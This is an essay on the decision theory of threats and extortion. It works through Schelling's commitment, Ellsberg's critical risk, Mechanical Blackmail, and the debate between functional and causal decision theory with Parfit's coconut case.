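# Refusing threats as a policy: why "don't give in to threats" is hard to state precisely

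## Threats, commitments and policies

A threat is a demand backed by the prospect of harm if you refuse. Robbers, kidnappers and blackmailers make threats, and so do unions, trade negotiators and nuclear powers. The usual advice is not to give in. The reasoning is that people make threats to get something, so nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in.

Economists began to work on the subject in the 1950s. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how anyone can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt both sides. Ellsberg (1968) took up the same question in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in March 1959. Both wrote mostly about the threatener's problem. Decision theorists, who study how one ought to choose, have since worked on the target's problem, and they disagree. Some would give in once a believable threat has been made,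 if giving in is less bad for the target than the threatened harm. Others would refuse as a matter of policy, give in only with a limited probability, or arrange beforehand that any threat is aimed at something harmless.

### The extortion game

A small game between a threatener and a target is enough to state most of the disagreement. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either executes the threat, which means inflicting the harm, or backs down.

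*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion feasible, gives this example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Write *g* for the threatener's gain if the target complies, and *d* for the target's loss from complying. Both are $1,000 in this case, though they can come apart: family photographs are worth a great deal to their owner and nothing to the thief. The harm to the target if the threatener executes is *h*, or $10,000. The execution cost *c*, $500 for Alice, is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, compared with never having made it. Finally, *b* is what the threatener would get by not threatening at all. In pure extortion *b* is zero, and the payoffs look like this:

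| Outcome | Threatener | Target | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, target complies | *g* | −*d* | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener executes | −*c* | −*h* | −$500 | −$10,000 |

*Extortion and trade negotiations* uses the same game tree, with conditions on the payoffs that make it a case of extortion. Compliance must be the threatener's best outcome, but leave the target worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than backing down or never threatening. In the notation above, *g*, *d* and *c* are all positive. The harm *h* must also exceed *d*, or the target would have no reason to consider complying.

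The letters cover all the consequences of an outcome, which can amount to much more than the cash. If other extortionists hear that Bob paid, his true *d* may be several times $1,000. Retaliation also changes the figures. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, Alice is in effect playing the original game with *c* at $2,500 and *h* at $11,000.

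### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

Suppose that Alice has made her threat, that nothing binds her to carry it out, and that both players know all the payoffs. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. Alice moves last. If Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and bring in nothing, so she backs down. Bob can foresee this, so he expects to lose nothing by refusing and $1,000 by complying, and he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she expects the threat to earn her nothing.

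This argument doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Alice could threaten to destroy a million dollars and Bob would still refuse, as long as pressing the button made her worse off and she was free not to press it.

Schelling distinguished this kind of threat from a plainer one. A country that threatens to fight if attacked is often only describing what it would want to do anyway. The puzzling case is a threat to do something that the threatener has no incentive to do, either before or after the other side acts. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, states that such a threat is credible only if carrying it out looks like the threatener's best response to a refusal. The threatener may prefer to carry it out, as a sadist or someone with a bad temper might. Or the threatener may expect to play again, and gain more from a reputation for carrying out threats than they lose by carrying out this one.

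Temper may matter more than the bare theory predicts. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a game in which the first player either shares or grabs. Sharing gives the first player $7 and the second $13. After a grab, the second player can accept, which gives the first player $17 and the second $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. By backward induction, the second player would accept a grab, since $3 is better than nothing, so the first player grabs. On this reasoning, a warning from the second player beforehand ("grab and I'll punish you") should make no difference.

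The paper then adds anger to the model. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 feels a frustration of 10, the difference between the two. His utility is his own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how much he wants to hurt whoever frustrated him. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth zero, so he punishes once θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. A second player who expected the grab feels no frustration and accepts. The warning works by changing expectations. If both players believe it, the second player doesn't expect a grab, so a grab frustrates him and gives him a motive to punish. In the paper's experiment, threats raised the rate of costly punishment and deterred the other player from grabbing. So even when the payoffs are known, the fact that carrying out a threat would lose someone money is not a reliable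 reason to think they won't do it.

### Commitment

A threatener without a temper can get the same result by commitment, which means visibly binding one's own later choice. Schelling's paradox is that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then leave him more than $1,000 worse off than walking away. The seller, who can see the bet, has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

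Alice can use the same device. Suppose she signs a contract to forfeit $600 if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. After a refusal, pressing would cost her $500 and backing down would cost her $600, so she would press. Bob now chooses between *d*, where he loses $1,000, and *h*, where he loses $10,000, so he pays. Commitment is attractive to threateners because, if it works, they pay neither the forfeit nor the cost of carrying out the threat.

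The contract may not work. Bob has to know about it, understand it and be unable to undo it. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If Bob refuses anyway, out of stubbornness or because he misread the contract, Alice has bound herself to an outcome they both hate.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

Most real threats fall between certain execution and certain bluff. Ellsberg used a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. He argued that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. He described four ways around this problem. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, or put up a forfeit, as Alice did. They can also leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be for the threatener. Finally,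 they can appear irrational, and the surest way to do that is to be irrational, as Ellsberg believed Hitler was.

None of these has to produce certainty. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, reconstructs the arithmetic, most of which Ellsberg left to a later lecture in the same series. Put the victim's loss at 0 for resisting without punishment, 20 for complying and 100 for resisting and suffering the punishment. Let *q* be the probability, in the victim's estimate, that the threatener will punish. Resisting then costs 100*q* on average and complying costs 20, so the victim does better to comply once *q* exceeds 1/5. With the letters from the extortion game, refusing costs *qh* on average and complying costs *d*, and the target should comply when

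*q* > *d*/*h*.

Ellsberg called the threshold the "critical risk" and used the same term in analysing nuclear war. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) defines the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American strike that would leave the Soviets indifferent between striking first and waiting. The ratio has the same form: what the Soviets would give up by striking rather than remaining at peace, divided by what they would lose if they waited and the Americans struck.

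Bob's critical risk is 1,000/10,000, or one in ten, so Alice can succeed without a watertight contract if Bob thinks there is slightly more than a 10% chance that she is serious. A larger demand requires a more credible threat. If she asked for $5,000, Bob would refuse unless he put the chance above one half.

Ellsberg's own illustration was a New York bank robbery in December 1958. An elderly woman handed a teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that two accomplices would make sure somebody got shot. The teller gave her $3,420. When the police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water. Tim Harford observes in a column reprinted as InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) that, by backward induction, the teller could have refused, because throwing the acid would have earned the woman only a longer sentence.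 But the money belonged to the bank, so the teller's *d* was close to zero, and so was his critical risk. Since refusing could have left him with acid in his face, a small doubt about whether she was rational was reason enough to pay.

### Acts and policies

Ellsberg's test compares the target's estimate *q* with the critical risk, *d*/*h*. It does not include the threatener's gain *g*, and *c* matters only so far as it affects *q*, because the test is a way of choosing an act after the threat has arrived. One can also choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation one might face, and judge the rule as a whole.

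Suppose Alice can predict how Bob would respond to a threat, and can commit to carrying out any threat she makes. If Bob's policy is to comply, threatening him earns her $1,000, so she does it and he loses $1,000. If his policy is to refuse, threatening him would cost her $500, so she doesn't and he loses nothing. A policy of refusing therefore leaves Bob $1,000 better off than a policy of complying. But once Alice has made a committed threat, refusing leaves him $9,000 worse off than complying. Both comparisons are correct, because the first lets Alice's decision to threaten depend on Bob's policy, while the second takes her threat as given.

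The example also assumes that Bob's policy comes first and Alice reacts to it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but it seems just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat and the target, foreseeing this, gives in.

Schelling wrote that the time for a target to show obstinacy is before the threatener has made the commitment, and that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threat is already in force. Some of his examples are policies enforced by a device or a written rule. A time lock on a bank vault makes it useless to threaten the staff. A Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was recorded protected them from angry students.

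A policy can also be to give in with some probability *p*, where *p* = 1 means always complying and *p* = 0 means always refusing. A committed threatener then expects to make *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* from a threat. For Alice, this is a gain of $1,000 when *p* = 1 and a loss of $500 when *p* = 0.

Bob has no time lock, however, and stating a policy does not bind him to follow it when the threat arrives. Whether he has reason to follow it then depends on his theory of rational choice.

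Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best, given what one now knows. A target who follows CDT gives in when a threat is credible enough, because nothing he does now can undo the fact that the threat was made. A threatener who follows CDT is also weak, because once the target refuses, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off. She therefore backs down unless something outside her own will binds her.

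Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to CDT. If Alice decided whether to threaten Bob by accurately predicting his response, her prediction depends on the same procedure Bob is now running, so when he imagines refusing, he also imagines Alice having predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for finding which facts depend on a decision procedure in this way, which they call perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

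An agent chooses updatelessly when it picks the policy that looks best given its beliefs before an observation, and keeps to that policy afterwards. Updatelessness concerns which beliefs an agent should choose from, and is distinct from FDT's account of what depends on the choice. The two often go together, and in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, agents choose among policies rather than single acts. An updateless target might disregard even good evidence that a threat is serious, because a policy of responding to such evidence would encourage threateners to produce it.

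The difference is clear in a problem without any threat, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and the traveller values her life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay, because she would gain nothing by it. She knows this in the desert, so her promise is a lie, and the driver almost certainly leaves her there. If the driver is equally likely to misjudge a lie and an honest promise, promising and paying has an expected cost of $10,990, of which $10,000 comes from the 1% chance that the driver disbelieves an honest promise. Promising and not paying has an expected cost of $990,000. FDT agents and updateless agents pay. The two camps mainly disagree about whether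 that reasoning carries over from keeping a promise to refusing a committed threat.

### Chicken and the Ultimatum Game

In pure extortion, the threatener has no claim on the target. Two standard games cover cases where both sides have something to divide, so *b* is above zero.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or hold course. Suppose holding course against a driver who swerves is worth 5, swerving alone is worth −1, both swerving is worth 0 to each, and a crash is worth −100 to each. Neither driver wants to hold course if the other will. A driver who visibly cannot swerve has therefore made a committed threat, and the other does best to swerve and take the −1. With these payoffs, swerving is better whenever the chance that the other driver holds course is above 5/104, or about 5%. The drivers could instead toss a coin to decide who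 swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average, so 2 is a natural value for *b*.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, the responder should accept even $1, since it is better than nothing, and a proposer who expects this will offer no more. But if the responder has a policy of refusing anything below $5, and the proposer knows it, the proposer's best offer is an even split, which makes *b* equal to $5 for each player.

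### The naive rule

If Alice reads Bob correctly before she acts, the simple rule "never comply with a demand backed by harm" serves him as well as anything could. She sees that he follows it and makes no threat, so he keeps his $10,000. Outside this example, the rule is incomplete in at least three ways.

The rule "don't give in to threats" does not define a threat. In the ultimatum game, a responder who will refuse any offer under $5 is also making a demand and backing it with a harm that costs the responder money to inflict. A proposer who followed the rule would have to offer $1, the responder would refuse, and both would get nothing.

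It also leaves open whether refusal prevents the threat. Bob's policy protects him because Alice checks it before deciding whether to threaten him. The woman with the glass knew nothing about the teller she approached, and she had already made the threat by the time he read her note. If the glass had held acid and she had meant what she wrote, a private rule of never paying would not have deterred her, and following it would have left his face disfigured.

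The rule also ignores *c*, the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat. Alice doesn't threaten a Bob who refuses, because pressing the button would cost her $500, and both of them know this. A real target usually has to guess at *c*. If it is zero, or if the threatener enjoys carrying out the threat, she loses nothing by threatening someone who always refuses, so the refusal gives her no reason to stop.

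## Paying or refusing once the threat has been made

Bob loses nothing by having a policy of refusing as long as Alice reads it and leaves him alone. His choice is harder if she threatens him anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this case using an example called Mechanical Blackmail, which they credit to an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

### Mechanical Blackmail

A threatener has information that would incriminate both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. The program also sends the target a letter when it starts. The threatener wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the target will pay on receiving the letter. Now that the letter has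 arrived, should the target pay?

In the notation of the extortion game, *g* and *d* are $1,000, while *c* and *h* are $1,000,000. Because *c* is a thousand times *g*, the threatener would lose on average unless she was more than 99.9% sure of payment, so she predicts the target's response first. The program commits her completely, so the threat is certain to be carried out if the target refuses, and Ellsberg's *q* is 1. The critical risk is only 1 in 1,000, so by his test the target should pay.

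A CDT agent pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. So does an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that agents should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. The threatener can foresee this, so she starts the program against both. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that either agent would gladly have paid beforehand for a device that bound them to refuse.

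CDT agents don't pay every blackmailer. In another of the paper's examples, an honest predictor writes to a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. He explains that he sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. In Mechanical Blackmail, paying does stop the program, so a CDT agent pays.

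### FDT's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule for an FDT agent as

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

*P* is a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *V* is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything that depends on it according to the graph, and leaves the rest alone. The FDT inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's own model that stands for whatever her decision procedure will recommend.

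The matching rule for a CDT agent is

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Observation = *x*].

The CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while the FDT agent sets the variable for her procedure's output. The CDT agent also treats the letter as a fixed fact in every scenario she considers, whereas the FDT agent uses it to choose which variable to set. She has one variable for what her procedure recommends on seeing a letter and another for what it recommends on seeing none, and she sets the first because she has received a letter.

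Call the FDT agent Fiona, as the paper does. She compares two hypotheticals:

- *Pay.* She sets the output for "letter" to paying. The threatener's prediction depends on that output, so the probability that she starts the program goes to about 1. The probability that Fiona loses $1,000,000 if she gets the letter goes to about 0. She loses $1,000.
- *Refuse.* She sets the output to refusing. If she gets the letter, she is now almost certain to lose $1,000,000. But the probability that the threatener starts the program goes to about 0, so she loses nothing.

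The second is better, so Fiona refuses. The threatener predicts this and leaves her alone. Even if she had the letter in hand, Fiona wouldn't want to switch temporarily to CDT, because in her hypotheticals a procedure that switched would lead the threatener to send the letter in the first place.

It is odd to ask what Fiona should do with the letter if the threatener is never wrong, because then she will never receive one. The question makes sense only if the threatener sometimes makes mistakes.

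### An imperfect predictor

Suppose the threatener has probability ε of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. If Fiona's policy is to pay, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter with probability ε and then loses $1,000,000, so refusing costs her ε × $1,000,000 on average.

| Error rate ε | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | FDT agent |
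|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | indifferent |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.09% for the case where Fiona refuses and 0.011% for the case where she pays. The second figure appears to be a mistake for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.

At 0.09%, Fiona refuses even while holding the letter and knowing that the threatener has misjudged her, and she loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this because they think it is better to be the kind of agent who decides this way.

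In general, an FDT agent in this game refuses when ε*h* < *d*, or

ε < *d*/*h*.

The right-hand side is Ellsberg's critical risk again, but he compares it with *q*, the chance that the threat is carried out after a refusal, while ε is the chance that a target who would refuse is threatened. In Mechanical Blackmail *q* is 1 and ε is tiny, so Ellsberg's test favors paying and the test with ε favors refusing. For Bob, *d*/*h* is 1/10, so refusing would be his better policy even if Alice mistakenly threatened nearly one in ten people who would refuse.

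So FDT agents give in to some threats. They pay if the demand is small enough, the harm is large enough, or the threatener takes little enough account of people's policies when choosing whom to threaten. A threatener who threatens everybody, whatever their policy, has an ε of 1.

### The case for paying

The case for paying begins with the people who get the letter. If a million targets all refuse and the error rate is 0.09%, about 900 of them get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. If a million targets all pay, they all get the letter and lose $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. Refusing therefore saves an average of $100 per target. But each of the 900 could have saved $999,000 by paying, and the other 999,100 would have been no worse off, because the threatener had already passed them over.

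Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes the point with a smaller demand in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The blog post gives the substance of his referee report. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants $1, once, to keep quiet. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT agents refuse because people who refuse are less likely to receive such a demand, but he can't see how that is relevant to someone who has already received one and can no longer avoid it. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could end up in this position. He also stipulates that you are certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

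James, a commenter on the post, objected that FDT agents do pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. He is right. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. At one in ten thousand, refusing would cost her $100 on average, so she pays. Schwarz replied that he only needs there to be some blackmailer reliable enough for FDT agents to refuse, and there is. Still, the required error rate explains part of the example's force. Nobody has met a blackmailer who is wrong less than once in a million, and a reader who imagines a more ordinary one will feel that paying is obviously right. With that blackmailer, it is right on either theory.

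In another reply, dxu, a user of the forum LessWrong, denies that the target knows the threat has really arrived. A threatener who predicts by imagining the target in detail creates a hypothetical target who also seems to be reading a letter. dxu argues that if you find yourself refusing, you are very likely the hypothetical target, and your refusal stops the real letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

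Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 case from premises the other accepts, and he doesn't claim to have refuted FDT with it.

### Refusing without a new decision theory

Someone who thinks it rational to pay can still want to be a person who refuses. There are several ways to become one, and none requires a decision theory other than causal decision theory (CDT).

Adopting a policy of refusing isn't enough, because a CDT agent would drop it once the threat arrived. *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (Pruss, 2015) suggests a fix for an agent who can permanently lower the value to himself of any outcome. He might do this by building a robot that will hurt him if he gives in, or by making a promise that it would be bad for him to break. To protect himself, he lowers the value of giving in to blackmailers who predict well and would not have threatened someone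 who would refuse.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the target's penalty for paying has to exceed *h* − *d*, or $999,000. Suppose he sets it at $1,000,000. Paying would then cost him $1,001,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so a CDT agent refuses, and the threatener can see that he will. If she starts the program anyway by mistake, he would like to cancel the penalty, but he can't raise the value of an outcome. He could make paying the better option only by making refusing even worse, and he would then lose $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so he keeps his commitment to refuse.

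Pruss explains that the model has penalties and no rewards because, if keeping a commitment earned a bonus, people would have reason to promise to do things they were going to do anyway, like eating breakfast. A robot clearly imposes a penalty, but it is less clear whether a promise does, at least when the person feels no guilt and nobody else knows about the promise. Pruss thinks that failing to keep a commitment itself makes a person's life go worse, whatever they feel about it.

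Schwarz proposes to change what the agent cares about. A victim with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit, so he prefers to refuse, and blackmailers rarely target CDT agents with a vengeful streak. Schwarz writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. Pride or vengefulness makes the target's refusal credible, much as anger makes threateners credible in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues.

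James also objected to this, arguing that if we may add to an agent's goals whenever its strategy does badly, we lose the distinction between goals and strategies and can no longer judge decision theories. His objection is fair against using pride to defend CDT as a complete account of success, but weaker against Schwarz's actual claim that evolution or an engineer could produce agents who resist blackmail without FDT. Pride is less sensitive to the error rate than FDT, though. An FDT agent pays once the error rate rises above 0.1%, while a victim whose pride is worth more than $999,000 to him refuses at any error rate.

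The third device is madness. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a robber who breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe containing gold. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children one by one unless he has the gold in five minutes. The owner has called the police, but they are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious if the owner ignores him, but even if he gets the gold, he may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car.

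The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some. He reels around the room and tells the robber that he loves his children, so he wants them shot. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and a man in this state is unlikely to note down a number plate, so the robber's best course is to run. The owner might hurt his family before the police arrive, but that risk is much smaller than the one he has removed. Parfit credits the idea to Schelling, and thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory of rationality.

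The drug works even though the robber has already made his threat, because he is standing there and can change his mind. In Mechanical Blackmail it would be useless once the letter had come, since the program doesn't watch the target and the threatener can't stop it. Pruss's penalty and Schwarz's pride also have to be in place before the threatener makes her prediction. (If she has bound herself before that, the target faces a further problem, which belongs with competing commitments.)

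Yudkowsky and Soares regard precommitment as a clumsy substitute for FDT, because it takes foresight and often money. An FDT agent acts as she would have committed herself to act, without having done anything beforehand. They conclude that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Parfit had argued against a similar principle more than thirty years earlier.

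### The coconut

Parfit agrees that it can be rational to make oneself a person who ignores threats, but he denies that this makes ignoring a threat rational. During the robbery, the drugged owner acts against everything he cares about. It was rational for him to get into that state, and it would be irrational to leave it while the robber is in the house, but his acts are still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

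He tests the idea on a desert island with two inhabitants who cannot deceive each other. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out her threats, even when doing so is worse for her. She makes the other inhabitant her slave by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer" and making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. She can see the change, so she stops threatening him. One day she forgets that he has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut he has just picked. He refuses, as he knew he would, and she sets off the bomb.

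Parfit thinks the man's refusal was irrational. Refusing to hand over the coconut was disastrous for him and better for nobody, and he knew that when he refused. But becoming a threat-ignorer was a good gamble, and Parfit would not call the man himself irrational for acting on a belief he had good reason to acquire.

This is Mechanical Blackmail with an imperfect predictor. The coconut corresponds to *d*, the man's life to *h*, and her lapse of memory to the predictor's error. If such lapses are rare enough, an FDT agent refuses and dies. Yudkowsky and Soares call that the right decision, and Parfit and Schwarz call it irrational, though all four would have advised the man to become a threat-ignorer.

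David Gauthier disagreed with Parfit, starting from the case of promises. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of agent, which Mintoff describes in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993). A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when keeping it is best for her. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair joint plan if she expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. When people can tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, constrained maximisers enter beneficial agreements that exclude straightforward maximisers. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for an agent to act on such a disposition, even when the act itself is against her interests.

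Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, bases the argument on whole courses of action. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crop is ready next week and the other's a fortnight from now, and the first is about to sell up and retire to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, helping in return would only leave him worse off. But he can't sincerely promise to help if he knows that he will have sufficient reason not to, and his neighbour, a good judge of sincerity, won't help without a sincere promise. The best course he can choose is to promise and then keep his word, and Gauthier argues that this gives him his reason to keep it. Edward McClennen had defended a similar idea, "resolute choice", in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He held that a rational agent can carry out a plan she had good reason to adopt even if another act now looks better when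 considered afresh. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys the arguments that rational agents can be resolute in this way. One is that it is rational not to reopen a settled question, and another is based on the benefits of following a good procedure for deliberating.

These arguments may not justify refusing a threat, because refusing a threat is not quite like keeping a promise. The farmer who keeps his promise ends up better off than if he had made no deal, while the man on the island who refuses the coconut ends up dead. Gauthier seems to have felt the difference. According to MacIntosh (2022), his 1984 theory covered both assurances and threats to retaliate, but his 1994 theory covered only assurances.

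Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, traces how Gauthier revised his position. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on any disposition one acquired in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. On that view it is rational to refuse to give up the coconut, and for a time Gauthier accepted this. He then added that one must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition did make one's life go better, so the man can rationally give up the coconut once the fatal threat arrives. Parfit responds with a variant in which ignoring threats has already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Because the disposition has done him more good than harm, the revised view still implies that it is rational for him to refuse and die.

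Parfit suggests that Gauthier could weaken his claim again and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for you. It would then be rational for the man to hand over the coconut. But it would also be rational for the farmer to break his promise if he could do it quickly and in secret, and Gauthier wanted to defend keeping promises. The weaker claim also makes it harder to deter threats, because a disposition to refuse that lapses as soon as the threat arrives won't deter a threatener who can foresee the lapse. If the disposition is firm enough to deter her, but she sometimes makes mistakes, the person she threatens will sometimes have to refuse even when refusing is ruinous.

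### Which agents do better?

In reply to judgements like Parfit's, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one you would hope your own daughter never adopted.

Schwarz answers that it depends on whom one counts. Among people who have to choose between paying and refusing, CDT agents do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the people who never got the letter. He grants that counting them is reasonable, at least when an agent's own dispositions prevented the letter, and that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT. An engineer would want to know this before building an agent. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. He adds that he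 can't prove this to someone who prefers the other test.

A CDT agent also can't settle the matter by saying that anyone holding the letter does better to pay, whatever the threatener has predicted. That comparison holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, and FDT agents say the prediction shouldn't be held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of the argument that one option is better whatever else is true, so we can't use that argument to choose between ways of constructing them.

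No decision theory is guaranteed to win even an engineer's test. Somebody might punish agents for using FDT, for example, and then it would be foolish to build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. They informally define a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Mechanical Blackmail is fair by this definition, because the threatener cares only whether the target will pay, not how he decides.

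They also admit that the definition is hard to make precise. Suppose that somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The punishment depends only on what agents do, but the game is obviously rigged against her.

Schwarz objects to the word "depends". A CDT agent can say that in Mechanical Blackmail the outcome also depends on whether the program is already running, which the target can't control by the time he chooses. On that reading the problem isn't fair, and FDT's better record in it doesn't count in its favor. Schwarz thinks the reading on which FDT wins is tailored to FDT, and he is right that nobody has supplied a neutral one. But the comparison in Mechanical Blackmail doesn't need a definition of fairness, because both sides can check that refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000.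 The definition matters for the much broader claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

Schwarz also offers a case where FDT seems to do worse than CDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing, even miserably. So FDT tells him to have children, while a CDT agent in his place has none and lives a better life. One commenter replied that the comparison is unequal because only the FDT agent's existence is at stake. Others argued that the father could not have faced quite the same problem. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that his father did. The example shows that an FDT agent considers much more than her own reputation, because she asks what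 would follow if her procedure gave a different answer wherever anyone runs it.

### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

To evaluate paying, Fiona has to suppose that her decision procedure outputs "pay" when given the letter. But the procedure is a mathematical function that outputs "refuse" for that input, so it could no more output "pay" than 6,288 + 1,048 could equal something other than 7,336. The formula avoids this difficulty by taking as given the graph *G*, which records what would change along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the graph.

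Schwarz has several worries about supposing that FDT's output were different. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. It would follow that the threatener would have stayed at home, but also that she would have made the threat anyway. The agent's probabilities would stop being coherent too, because the agent would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. And it isn't clear what else to hold fixed. If supposing a different answer to one problem changes the procedure's answers to others, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

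The reply is that people reason this way all the time. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only enough of that ability to work out how a prediction of her would change if her answer did. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, adds that every deterministic chooser faces the same difficulty. If the best action is *b* and the agent's procedure is sure to find it, then when she asks what would happen if she chose *c*, she is asking about an output that her procedure can't give.

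Schwarz denies that CDT agents need to suppose anything impossible. Asking what would happen if you paid means imagining an ordinary event at a particular time, and philosophers have detailed accounts of how to do that. This seems right, though incomplete. Topper shows that a deterministic agent considers acts she will not perform, but she can do so without describing them as mathematically impossible.

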